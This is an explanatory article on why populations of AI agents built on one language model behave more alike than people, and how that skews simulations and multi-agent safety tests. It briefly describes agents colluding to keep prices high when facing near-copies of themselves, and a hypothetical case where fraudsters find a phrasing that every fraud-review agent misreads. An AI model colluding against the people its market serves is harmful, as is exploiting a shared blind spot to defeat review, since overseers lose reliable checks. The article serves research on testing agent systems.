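# Behavioral homogeneity in populations of AI agents, and what it hides from safety tests

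## What is a homogeneous population of AI agents, and why do safety tests use one?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with instructions, a memory and often tools, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. A population of agents is a group of them in a shared setting, such as a market, a discussion forum or a simulated town. The population is homogeneous when its members behave more alike than the members of the group it represents, usually because every agent runs on the same language model. Researchers build such populations to learn what many AI agents will do when they interact, and as cheap substitutes for groups of people.

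### From one model to many agents

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs.

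A setting called temperature controls how often the draw lands on a less likely token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at T = 1. At T = 0.5 these become roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent, and at T = 2 roughly 47, 33 and 19 percent. When T is near zero, the software picks the most likely token practically every time. Temperature changes how evenly the probability is spread, but not which token is most likely.

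The probabilities come from training, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes in stages. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across huge collections of text. In post-training, they show the model examples of instructions followed well and tune it toward the answers that human raters, or another model standing in for them, prefer. This makes the model useful and keeps it from repeating the worst text on the web. It also changes the distribution that every later draw comes from.

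To make an agent, developers wrap the model in code that writes its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its situation. Van Duijn and colleagues call this code the harness. Two agents can share one model and differ only in the text the harness gives it, so developers can create a whole population from a single model. Each agent gets a persona, a written description of the character it is to play.

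Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), for example, built a social network for *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* using personas from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. For each persona, they put a real account's display name, biography and up to five old posts into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before everything else. One biography describes an analyst of the "agent economy" with an interest in platform economics and trust. Changing the biography and posts turns the same model into a different agent. Trying to make agents differ in this way is called persona conditioning, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

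### What the tests look for

Some of these tests simulate a town. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes one with more than 40 locations, where agents with roles such as engineer or conflict mediator talk, keep diaries and vote on rules at a town hall. Other tests simulate a social network, where agents read a feed and decide what to post or answer, or a market, where agents set prices or divide up customers. Others use a review panel, where several agents check the same transaction, document or plan.

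Safety tests examine groups of agents because good behavior in isolation guarantees little about behavior in a group. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, point out that agents that would never spread a falsehood on their own can still pass one along until it is widespread in the group. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from the Australian research organization Gradient Institute, make simulation the main method of testing before deployment. They argue that an agent's next step depends on everything it has seen so far, so the same agent may act quite differently after several rounds with others than it did at the start, a change that single-prompt tests don't detect.

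Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of such groups into three kinds:

- **Miscoordination** is failure among agents that want the same thing. In a small driving experiment, they trained one model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, which have drivers pull over to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without the special training.
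- **Conflict** arises among agents whose goals differ. They define it broadly, as any outcome that the agents could have improved on for at least one of them at no cost to the rest. A fishery that its users empty is an example. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark of shared fisheries, pastures and pollution limits, the best of 15 models kept the resource alive only 54 percent of the time.
- **Collusion** is cooperation where nobody outside the group wants it. After German petrol stations took up pricing algorithms in 2017 (much simpler programs than language models), margins rose by 28 percent in local markets with two competitors.

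Similarity between agents affects all three, for better or worse. Agents that follow the same driving rules get out of the ambulance's way. Hammond and colleagues note that an agent facing a near-copy of itself may also reason that the copy will make the same choice it does, so cooperating is the better choice. Such cooperation is welcome between neighbors who share a lake, but it could keep prices high between two sellers.

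### Why one model

According to Roytburg and Ippolito, most studies of how agents behave in groups run every agent on the same underlying model. Akkil and colleagues note that, among the best-known simulated towns, Smallville used one model and Project Sid used one vendor. Smallville, a 2023 Stanford simulation, started the genre, and Project Sid put large numbers of agents into the game Minecraft.

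Safety tests use homogeneous populations partly because of cost. Copying an agent is easy, but every copy needs computing power, and Hammond and colleagues judge a large population of the most advanced agents too expensive to simulate. They suggest tuning smaller models to act as proxies. Mixing models adds to the expense because testers must also work out which effects come from the mix. Roytburg and Ippolito needed 214 simulations to do this for five fairly small models. They ran 12 of the 24 possible assignments of four models to four groups of personas, each of them twice.

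The other reason is experimental control. If a researcher changes only the voting rule in a simulated town, a change in the outcome probably comes from the rule. A second model would be one more thing to account for. Akkil and colleagues varied the model instead. They ran five parallel worlds for 15 days with identical roles and starting conditions, four of them on one model each and the last on a mixture. Outcomes ranged from stable government to the collapse of the whole population. Chance may explain some of that difference, since there was only one world per condition. Even so, a finding from a one-model town is best read as a finding about that model until somebody repeats it with another. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) also compares models and reaches a similar view, treating the choice of model as a substantive assumption of any simulation.

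### Where variety comes from

Imagine asking the agents in a town whether to close the main street to cars. Put the question ten times to one agent, wiping its memory in between, and any differences come from the random draw of tokens. Put it to ten personas on one model, among them a cyclist and a taxi driver, and the biographies add differences of their own. Give the taxi driver's biography to models from several developers, and now differences in training come in too. For answers on a numerical scale, the total spread splits up accordingly:

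total variance = variance between models + variance between personas on the same model + variance between repeated answers from one persona

In a one-model population, the term for models is zero by construction. Whatever variety remains has to come from the personas and the dice.

Roytburg and Ippolito rotated the same personas through different models, which let them separate the persona's effect from the model's on the number of comments an agent's posts drew. In networks of two models, the underlying model explained 10.2 percent of the variance in comments and the persona 8.6 percent. In networks of four, the figures were 31.7 and 5.6 percent. These results measure how much attention agents attract, so they don't show how much personas affect an agent's opinions or strategies. Personas also affected how the agents wrote. From word choice alone, a classifier could name the right persona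 33 percent of the time, 14 times the rate of guessing, and the right model 92 percent of the time.

Convergence is a separate problem, in which agents lose variety over time as they read and answer one another. Each message an agent reads becomes part of the text from which its model computes the next answer, so ten agents that start out disagreeing can end up agreeing. Reid and colleagues distinguish this conformity, which develops during the conversation, from the blind spots that agents on one model share before it begins. A tester can tell how much of the final agreement was there from the start by polling the agents privately, letting them talk and then polling them again. Roytburg and Ippolito tried to keep agents from crowding onto the same posts by adding random noise to the ranking in each agent's feed, so that the agents would not all see the same list.

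### Less varied than whom?

Calling a population homogeneous implies a comparison with another group, called the reference population. A simulation may represent people, as when agents play voters or villagers, or AI agents that somebody is going to deploy, and these two cases need different standards.

A simulation of people should match human variety, and by that standard the agents in *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) would be a poor model of a village. In experiments on cooperation, roughly 30 percent of human participants are free riders, who benefit from a common pool without contributing. None of the paper's 540 agents managing a shared resource took the maximum, including 141 for whom heavy extraction was the only way to stay solvent and would have harmed nobody else. Between 22 and 32 percent of those 141 agents went bankrupt instead.

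A simulation of deployed agents should match the deployed mix, which may itself be uniform. Reid and colleagues advise testers to configure agents exactly as they will be deployed, because a reworded prompt or a new tool in effect makes a different agent. They also describe using one base model for all agents as the status quo inside organizations, since variety takes resources and gives up the benefits of standardization. Hammond and colleagues think a great many agents across the economy will probably run on a handful of models, because only a few developers can afford to build leading ones.

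Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that uses five agents to catch fraud. Each agent has its own job, but all five are fine-tuned variants of one base model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model misreads, so all five agents pass the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Reid and colleagues call this failure monoculture collapse. If each agent misses one fraud in ten, all five miss the same fraud once in 100,000 times when their misses are independent, but once in ten when they always miss the same ones. Mistakes that coincide more often than chance would predict are called correlated errors, and they remove most of the benefit the extra reviewers were supposed to add.

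Suppose the company had run those five agents in a simulator before launch. The simulation would have been a faithful test of the product, and its purpose would have been to find the blind spot the agents share. It would have been a poor model of five human investigators, because people with different career backgrounds tend to miss different things.

A test that uses only one model may not suit deployed agents. Open platforms bring together agents from many owners, on many models and with conflicting instructions, and Akkil and colleagues found that agents on the same model behaved differently in mixed populations. But a mix of models from different developers can be less varied than it looks. Reid and colleagues point out that these models share a basic architecture, much of their training data and similar post-training methods.

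### Same average, different outcome

Simulated people often match the average of real people's answers but not the spread. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), agents captured central tendencies well, but their answers varied 20 to 300 times less than people's. This is harmless for some purposes, such as learning whether a group leans for or against a policy, which requires only the average.

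Homogeneity stops being harmless when people act only past a certain point. Suppose ten depositors each have a score for how worried they are about their bank. Any depositor whose score is above 7 withdraws, and each withdrawal adds one point to the score of everyone who remains. In a bunched group, all ten scores are 5. In a spread-out group, the scores are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Both groups average 5, but the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0 for the bunched group and 6 for the spread-out one.

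In the bunched group, nobody withdraws because nobody is above 7. In the spread-out group, the depositors at 8 and 9 leave at once. Their withdrawals add two points to every other score, so the depositors who began at 6 and 7 leave too. The four withdrawals have now added four points to each remaining score, enough to make the two who began at 5 and the one who began at 4 leave. After these seven withdrawals, the last three depositors also leave. A tester who used the bunched group to represent the spread-out one would have wrongly reported that the bank was safe. Social scientists call this a threshold model, and Pierucci and colleagues count such models among the standard explanations of how small local reactions add up to a pattern in the whole group.

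The error can also go in the opposite direction. If the depositors ignore one another and bad news adds three points to every score, all ten in the bunched group withdraw on the same day, while four in the spread-out group leave their money in.

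## How much less varied than people are the personas of one model?

Ten depositors with identical scores are an extreme case. Agents with different personas do give different answers, and researchers can compare their variety with that of people by giving both groups the same questionnaire or game. In most of these tests, agents vary much less than people. The size of the gap depends on the model, the task and the kind of variety measured, and on a few questions agents vary more than people do.

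### Averages that match, spreads that don't

The earliest evidence came from surveys. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early language model, the demographic profiles of thousands of real survey respondents. Its answers reproduced many of the links between background, attitudes and voting found among those respondents. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, point out that this comparison did not settle whether agents within a social group varied as much as people do. James Bisbee and colleagues examined this in 2024 using the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. ChatGPT's average answers were close to the human averages but varied much less, and statistical analysis of its answers sometimes supported the opposite conclusion than the human answers did. The same prompt also produced different distributions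 of answers at different times.

Giving a model more information about each person did not make its personas as varied as people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) pooled 19 studies of digital twins, agents that each represent one real person and work from that person's earlier survey answers. According to *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. A twin's answers also correlated at only about 0.2 with those of the person it represented.

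Many researchers don't check whether their agents vary as much as people do. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 influential simulation studies from 2023 to 2025, of which 14 compared agents with human data. All 14 compared averages, but only nine compared variance. Seven of those nine found that the agents varied too little, and none reported that the variance matched that of people.

### The shape of a population

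A standard deviation measures the spread of answers to one question at a time. A population can have a realistic spread on every question and still consist of a few types, if the agents that agree on one question also agree on all the others. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore treated each agent's answers to a whole questionnaire as a single point, and compared the distribution of these points with the distribution for people.

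Xiao and colleagues drew 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, politics, hobbies, criminal record and personality. They discarded 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. Eight models took the Big Five Inventory as each of the remaining 1,144 personas. This personality test has 44 statements that respondents rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). For comparison, the researchers had answers from 2,058 people in the United States. The agents' answers fell into a few clusters despite their different personas, which the researchers called persona collapse.

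Their simplest measure is the effective number of answers, which shows how many of the five options a population really uses on one item:

E = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅²)

Here p₁ is the share of respondents who answer 1, and so on. If every option gets 20 percent, E is 5. If 84 percent answer 3, 8 percent answer 1, and 8 percent answer 5, the squared shares add up to about 0.72 and E is about 1.4, close to the value of 1 it would have if everyone gave the same answer.

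Coverage measures how much of the human cloud the agents reach. Picture a sphere around each person that extends to that person's k-th nearest human neighbor, where k is a fixed number:

coverage = people with at least one agent inside their sphere / all people

A coverage of 0.16 means that 84 percent of people have no simulated counterpart nearby.

The agents may still sit in clumps, which the Hopkins statistic detects. Take a random sample of agents, and the same number of random points in the region that the agents occupy. A is the total distance from the random points to their nearest agents, and B is the total distance from the sampled agents to their nearest fellow agents:

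H = A / (A + B)

In a random scatter, A and B are about equal and H is about 0.5. In a clumped population, agents have close neighbors while many random points land in empty space, so A is much larger than B and H approaches 1.

Even a population with high coverage can be too simple. In one illustration by Xiao and colleagues, a single line passes through enough of the human neighborhoods to reach a coverage of 0.89. Local intrinsic dimension catches this by estimating in how many independent ways members differ from those most like them. Imagine doubling the radius of a circle around one agent. The number of neighbors inside roughly doubles if the agents lie along a line and quadruples if they spread over a surface. In d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2 to the power d. With r₁ to r_k as the distances to the k nearest neighbors, the estimate is:

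LID = −1 / (average of log(rᵢ / r_k) for i from 1 to k − 1)

The table below gives the results for the eight models, starting with the four general-purpose models, followed by the four for role-play. The last two columns show how closely agents follow their assigned personality and how far apart agents with high and low levels of a trait end up.

| Population | Effective answers | Coverage | Hopkins | Local dimension | Fidelity | Trait gap |
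|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.69 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.36 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.98 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.02 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.23 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 1.36 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 2.35 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
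| HER-32B | 3.58 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 4.49 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model comes close to people on all the measures. Qwen3-4B's personas cover 80 percent of the human neighborhoods, but their local dimension is half that of people. CoSER-Llama-8B's personas chose the middle answer 84 percent of the time.

MiniMax-M2-Her's personas vary along more local dimensions than people do, use more of the answer scale and show no clumping, so a tester looking only for variety would choose this model. Yet 94 percent of people have no MiniMax persona whose answers are close to theirs. Each persona also wrote three introductions of itself, and only 17 percent of the variation in MiniMax's style came from differences between personas. The rest came from random differences between drafts by the same persona.

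Adding personas doesn't close the gap. Xiao and colleagues repeated the analysis with populations of 50 to 1,100. Coverage and local dimension grew slowly and stayed far below the human values, while the agents clumped more.

Training a model to play characters doesn't increase coverage either. CoSER-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B with extra training on characters from literature, and its coverage is a third of the original's. Similar training lowered Qwen3-32B's coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. Coverage fell to 0.38 in HER-32B, which also went through reinforcement learning (training by reward), although local dimension recovered somewhat.

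Which models vary most depends on the task. Xiao and colleagues also had the personas judge 131 moral dilemmas. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most collapsed model on the personality test, had the highest local dimension on the dilemmas and used 4.27 effective answers. Qwen3-4B, which had the best coverage on personality, used only 1.20, and all its personas gave the same answer on 17 dilemmas. Without human answers to the dilemmas, we can't tell how much variety would be right. But the personas' politics explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model, so the remaining variety had little to do with their political views.

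On average, agents mentioned gender in 89 percent of their self-introductions and country in 86 percent, but age in only 30 percent and social class in 23 percent. An agent can convey class through a job or a neighborhood, so the low rate for class doesn't prove that the models ignored it. Still, HER-32B refused to play one accountant partly because high neuroticism and low agreeableness "might not align with a stable accounting career", so this population would leave out a kind of accountant that exists.

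Two design choices should make the simulated population more varied than the human one, which makes the shortfall more striking. The personas combine attributes at random, which produces many unusual characters, and they come from several countries, while the human respondents are all American. Some of the clumping, however, probably comes from the persona descriptions. They specify each personality trait as low, neutral or high, so a model that follows them will tend to produce three clumps per trait, where people form a continuum.

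### Flattening and caricature

Fidelity is the rank correlation between the trait level in a persona and the agent's score on the test, where 1 is a perfect match. The trait gap is the difference between the average scores of "high" and "low" agents, divided by the standard deviation within those groups. All five models with a fidelity above 0.9 have a gap of more than 6 standard deviations.

Xiao and colleagues compare this with gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 between ordinary human groups, such as men and women. That comparison is too strict, because nobody selected those groups for their personality. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top third of people differs from the bottom third by about 4 standard deviations. By this standard, the five models still exaggerate the gap by a factor of two to three.

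The trait gap also shows how little agents within a group differ. Scores run from 1 to 5, so two groups' averages can be at most 4 points apart. Qwen3-32B's average gap of 13.7 standard deviations is therefore possible only if the standard deviation within each group is about 0.3 points or less, which means the agents meant to be extraverts all get nearly the same score.

Simulated personas can differ too little within a group, which researchers call flattening, and too much between groups, which they call caricature. The two errors can offset each other in the total variance. Suppose young people give a proposal an average rating of 3.2 and older people 2.8, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If the groups are equally large, the total variance is 1.04, and the age difference accounts for only 0.04 of it. In a simulation where every young agent answers 4 and every older agent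 answers 2, the total variance is 1.00. That is close to the real figure, but all of it comes from the age difference, and the disagreement among people of the same age is missing.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found this pattern in much more realistic personas. They built each of 14,000 agents from the attributes of one respondent to the European Social Survey, covering 28 countries, and compared the agents' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. They set the variance of the human answers to 1 and split the agents' variance into a part that the persona predicts and a remainder:

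| Respondents | Predicted by the persona | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

Gemini's total variation is only 13 percent below the human total. But agents who share a profile mostly agree with each other, while people who share one still disagree about most things. Some of that human disagreement is inconsistency, since people misread questions and change their minds. Suchecki and Florès found that agents were far more predictable than people even assuming that half the variance in human answers is noise.

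On some questions, caricature outweighs flattening, so the agents' answers vary more than people's. This happened on six of the 15 questions for Gemini and two for GPT-5-mini. On whether obedience is among the most important things for children to learn, the variance predicted by the persona was larger in both models than the total variance among people. On other questions, flattening is stronger. One person in five is "not at all interested" in politics, but the agents chose that answer about once in a thousand times.

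The agents produced these results by relying heavily on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. When asked about their responsibility to reduce climate change, GPT-5-mini's agents relied mostly on how much their persona cared about nature, which accounted for 62 percent of the predictable variance in their answers. Among people, it accounted for 25 percent, less than the country they lived in. Across all 15 questions, human answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, while each model's answers varied along about five.

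Repeating the questions restores little of the missing individual variation. When Suchecki and Florès asked 1,000 GPT-5-mini agents each question three times, the differences between runs amounted to 12 percent of the remaining variation among people.

### Descriptions that compress as they grow

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that longer persona descriptions can make agents less distinct inside the model. They began with personas that specified only age and gender, then added attributes such as education, decision-making style and background. All the agents answered the same questions about advertising, web design and lifestyle. As a model writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these into one list per persona and measured the distance between every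 pair.

In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance between personas fell from 14.38 for the simplest personas to 5.90 for the most detailed. It also fell by more than half in a smaller Qwen model and a larger Llama model. Rewording or lengthening a persona without adding attributes had no such consistent effect, so length was not the main cause. Combinations such as education and gender kept personas apart, while political identity and income often drew them together. The distance shrank less in versions of the models without instruction tuning, a part of post-training.

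Distances between internal representations don't show directly how agents behave, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested behavior. They picked pairs of human groups that disagree strongly about politics, moral dilemmas or the look of websites, and tested whether the agents playing those groups disagreed most where the people did. The correlation between human and agent disagreement was −0.37 for GPT-4o on websites, and the best result for any model was 0.30, on politics. These figures probably understate the agents' ability somewhat, because the chosen pairs all disagree strongly, which leaves little variation to track. Even so, agents that preserved human disagreements would be unlikely to produce negative correlations.

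### From answers to strategies

Differences on a questionnaire can also disappear when agents interact. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) asked agents for their views on topics such as taxes and immigration, then paired them for a conversation. Pairs with opposing views rarely disagreed outright and usually ended up neutral. Economic games test behavior more directly, because each player must choose a move.

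In one guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to average 50 picks 33. Someone who expects everybody to reason that way picks 22, and so on toward zero. Wu and colleagues compare GPT-4's choices with human ones. Both cluster at 33, 50 and 66, but GPT-4 picked the other numbers far less often. Simulating people with GPT-4 would therefore show which lines of reasoning are popular, but not how many people follow a different one or none at all.

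The money-request game tests similar reasoning. Two players each ask for a whole amount between 11 and 20 and receive it, with a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Asking for 19 therefore earns the bonus against a player who asks for 20, and asking for 18 earns it against one who asks for 19. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) gives 17 as the most common human choice. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) reports 1,000 sessions per model. The models' distributions of choices did not resemble that of the 108 people in the original experiment. The models also differed greatly from one another, and larger ones were not reliably more humanlike.

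Each of a model's choices can look human even when a large set of them does not. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT's choices passed for human in every game but were more uniform than those of smaller open models such as Llama and Qwen. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also finds in earlier research that models look human in aggregate and become more deterministic as they grow more capable. A match can also be short-lived. In Bin Tareaf's tests of open models, average first contributions to a shared pool matched people's for eight of 11 models, but no model matched the level that human contributions eventually reach.

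*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models and 360 Americans chose between the same pairs of gambles. The models fell into two groups, reasoning models and conversational models. Among seven leading models, choices within a group correlated at more than 0.8, and no model's choices correlated with people's at more than 0.42.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a standard formula for risky choice to the decisions. The parameter for risk attitude was 0.87 for people and between 0.79 and 0.93 for the leading models, so the typical attitude was about the same. People and models differed more in decisiveness, which is how consistently a chooser takes the option that scores higher under the formula. When the gambles involved losses, the human value was near zero, meaning that people as a group split almost evenly between the options. Six of the seven models were far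 more decisive. The similarity in risk attitude is the weaker finding, because another version of the formula produced a very different value for people. Since the models had no personas, the experiment compares hundreds of different people with repeated runs of a single agent.

### What current models add

Xiao and colleagues tested mostly open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and none of the general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Larger models could do better. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave personas to 12 models and scored them on 30 findings from studies of people. Every model averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer and bigger models did not reliably score higher. But the scoring compares averages and effects, so a population in which every agent gave the average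 human answer could get full marks on the attitude questions.

Tests without personas give more direct evidence on variety. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) sorts replies to 1,280 requests for advice by style. Human replies spanned the equivalent of 3.87 styles, compared with 1.45 for Gemini 3 Pro, 1.24 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.01 for GPT-5.1.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a game about a race between two AI companies. In each round, both companies choose either safe development or faster, unsafe development. The company ahead at the end wins a prize but then risks losing everything, and the risk grows with the share of unsafe rounds. Pham and colleagues sorted 341 human players into four types and assigned each model's games to the nearest type. The effective number of types in the table uses the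 same formula as the effective number of answers.

| Players | Cautious starters | Aggressive starters | Catch-up players | Persisters | Effective number of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.0% | 49.9% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 51.7% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 11.7% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14.2% | 59.2% | 26.7% | 0% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.5% | 20.8% | 1.7% | 0% | 1.6 |
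| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.7% | 78.3% | 20.0% | 0% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 1.0 |

Most models are less varied than people by this count, but two are about as varied, with a different mix of types. The four types are coarse, and a finer analysis of the first five rounds found 11 patterns of play. People showed all 11, while every Claude Opus 5 game fit one of two. Part of this difference comes from the setup. The analysis covered 340 people but only 60 trajectories per model, so rare patterns had less chance to appear in the models' games. Each model also played against itself, so it faced a narrower range of opponents than people did.

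Personas would probably widen these distributions. In races among three to five companies, Pham and colleagues gave GPT-5-nano personas with different attitudes to risk. Agents in the lead chose unsafe development 6 percent of the time with the most cautious personas, 63 percent with the boldest, and 20 percent with no persona. But these personas describe the trait that matters most in the game. A biography that never mentions risk may change an agent's choices much less, since Suchecki and Florès's agents relied heavily on the attribute closest to the question.

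## Why do the agents come out alike, and why does talking make them more so?

If training has concentrated most of a model's probability on a few answers, agents running on that model will give the same answers even when their personas differ. Part of this concentration follows from the mathematics of training, and experiments on models at different stages of training show where more of it arises. When agents read one another's messages, further causes make them more alike, and these are harder to separate.

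### How reward training concentrates probability

Post-training usually includes a stage in which developers score a model's answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is called the reward. A model can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single prompt, let p(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, q(y) the trained model's probability, and R(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximize this average, in which each answer counts in proportion to q(y):

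average of [ R(y) − β · log( q(y) / p(y) ) ]

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different. β sets the weight of the penalty.

To find the best q, consider moving a sliver of probability onto answer y. Per unit of probability, this changes the total by:

R(y) − β · log( q(y) / p(y) ) − β

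At the optimum, this value must be the same for every answer. Otherwise, moving probability from an answer with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the total. Setting the expression equal to a constant and solving for q gives:

q(y) = p(y) · exp( R(y) / β ) / Z

Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β).

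GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this optimum leaves little variety under common settings. An answer's probability depends exponentially on its reward, so tiny differences in reward have large effects when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by exp(10), or about 22,000. Giving answers equal rewards leaves their relative odds unchanged. If every correct solution earns a reward of 1, one that was 100 times as likely as another before training is still 100 times as likely afterward, whatever the value of β.

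Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the rewards themselves also favor common answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge easily processed statements as truer. Human raters may therefore prefer familiar text even when it is no better, a tendency that Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. Their model of the reward adds this bias to an answer's true quality U(y), using the starting model's probability to measure familiarity:

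R(y) = U(y) + α · log p(y)

The number α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for q turns the second term into another power of p(y):

q(y) is proportional to p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( U(y) / β )

Suppose three answers are equally good and the starting model gives them probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, which rescale to about 88.5, 11.1 and 0.4 percent. Among 1,000 identical agents, the number giving the third answer falls from about 100 to about 4. Sampling the starting model at a temperature of one third would change these three probabilities in the same way, but here the change is in the model's weights, before a tester chooses any temperature.

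Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair sharing a prompt and a correctness score, and measured how predictable each answer was to a model without post-training. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when one model was used to measure predictability and 0.65 when another was used.

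This experiment is evidence that the bias exists, but the claim that the bias narrows models is an inference from the formula. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more helpful and more predictable. The formula also describes the best possible result of training, which a real training run may not reach.

Replacing human raters with models may not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier experiments suggesting that models used as judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it, and that this explains their apparent preference for their own writing. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable text when it acts as a judge.

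### Where in training the variety disappears

Post-training includes other stages besides reward training, and one of them often removes more variety. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, normally comes first. It involves no reward, so the derivation above doesn't cover it. Preference training comes next and teaches the model to favor the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model's own attempts, often using a program that checks whether they are correct.

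In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the variety of answers after each stage of post-training in Olmo 3, a family of open models with published training data. They collected 16 answers per prompt across 15 tasks, from mathematics to creative writing, and compared their meanings using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the variety in the base model, which has had no post-training.

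| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two other models. Instruct was fine-tuned from the already narrowed Think model on examples from more sources, and it recovered a median of 40 percent of the lost variety. Training data therefore probably matter as much as the training method, although the two datasets also differed in other ways. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and kept nearly all of its variety. This doesn't test typicality bias, because RL-Zero was trained mainly on checkable tasks such as mathematics and code.

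Some of the loss of variety is desirable, because training also removes wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 percent of the drop remained on a set of programming problems and 83 percent on a test of following instructions. The loss was especially large on PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested values, where Think lost 78 percent of the base model's variety. Simulated voters and villagers face similar questions.

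### Did the base model already have favorites?

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) provides evidence that post-training is the main cause. It compares a base model, Qwen3-14B, with its post-trained version on 200 questions, sampling ten answers to each and grouping those with similar wording. The base model averaged 9.26 groups and the post-trained model 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group on 1 percent of questions for the base model and 28.5 percent for the post-trained model. The paper concludes that post-training causes the sameness and that pretraining, the earlier stage of learning to predict text, does not. The results support the claim about post-training well for this model, but the evidence for ruling out pretraining is weaker because grouping by wording can count one idea several times.

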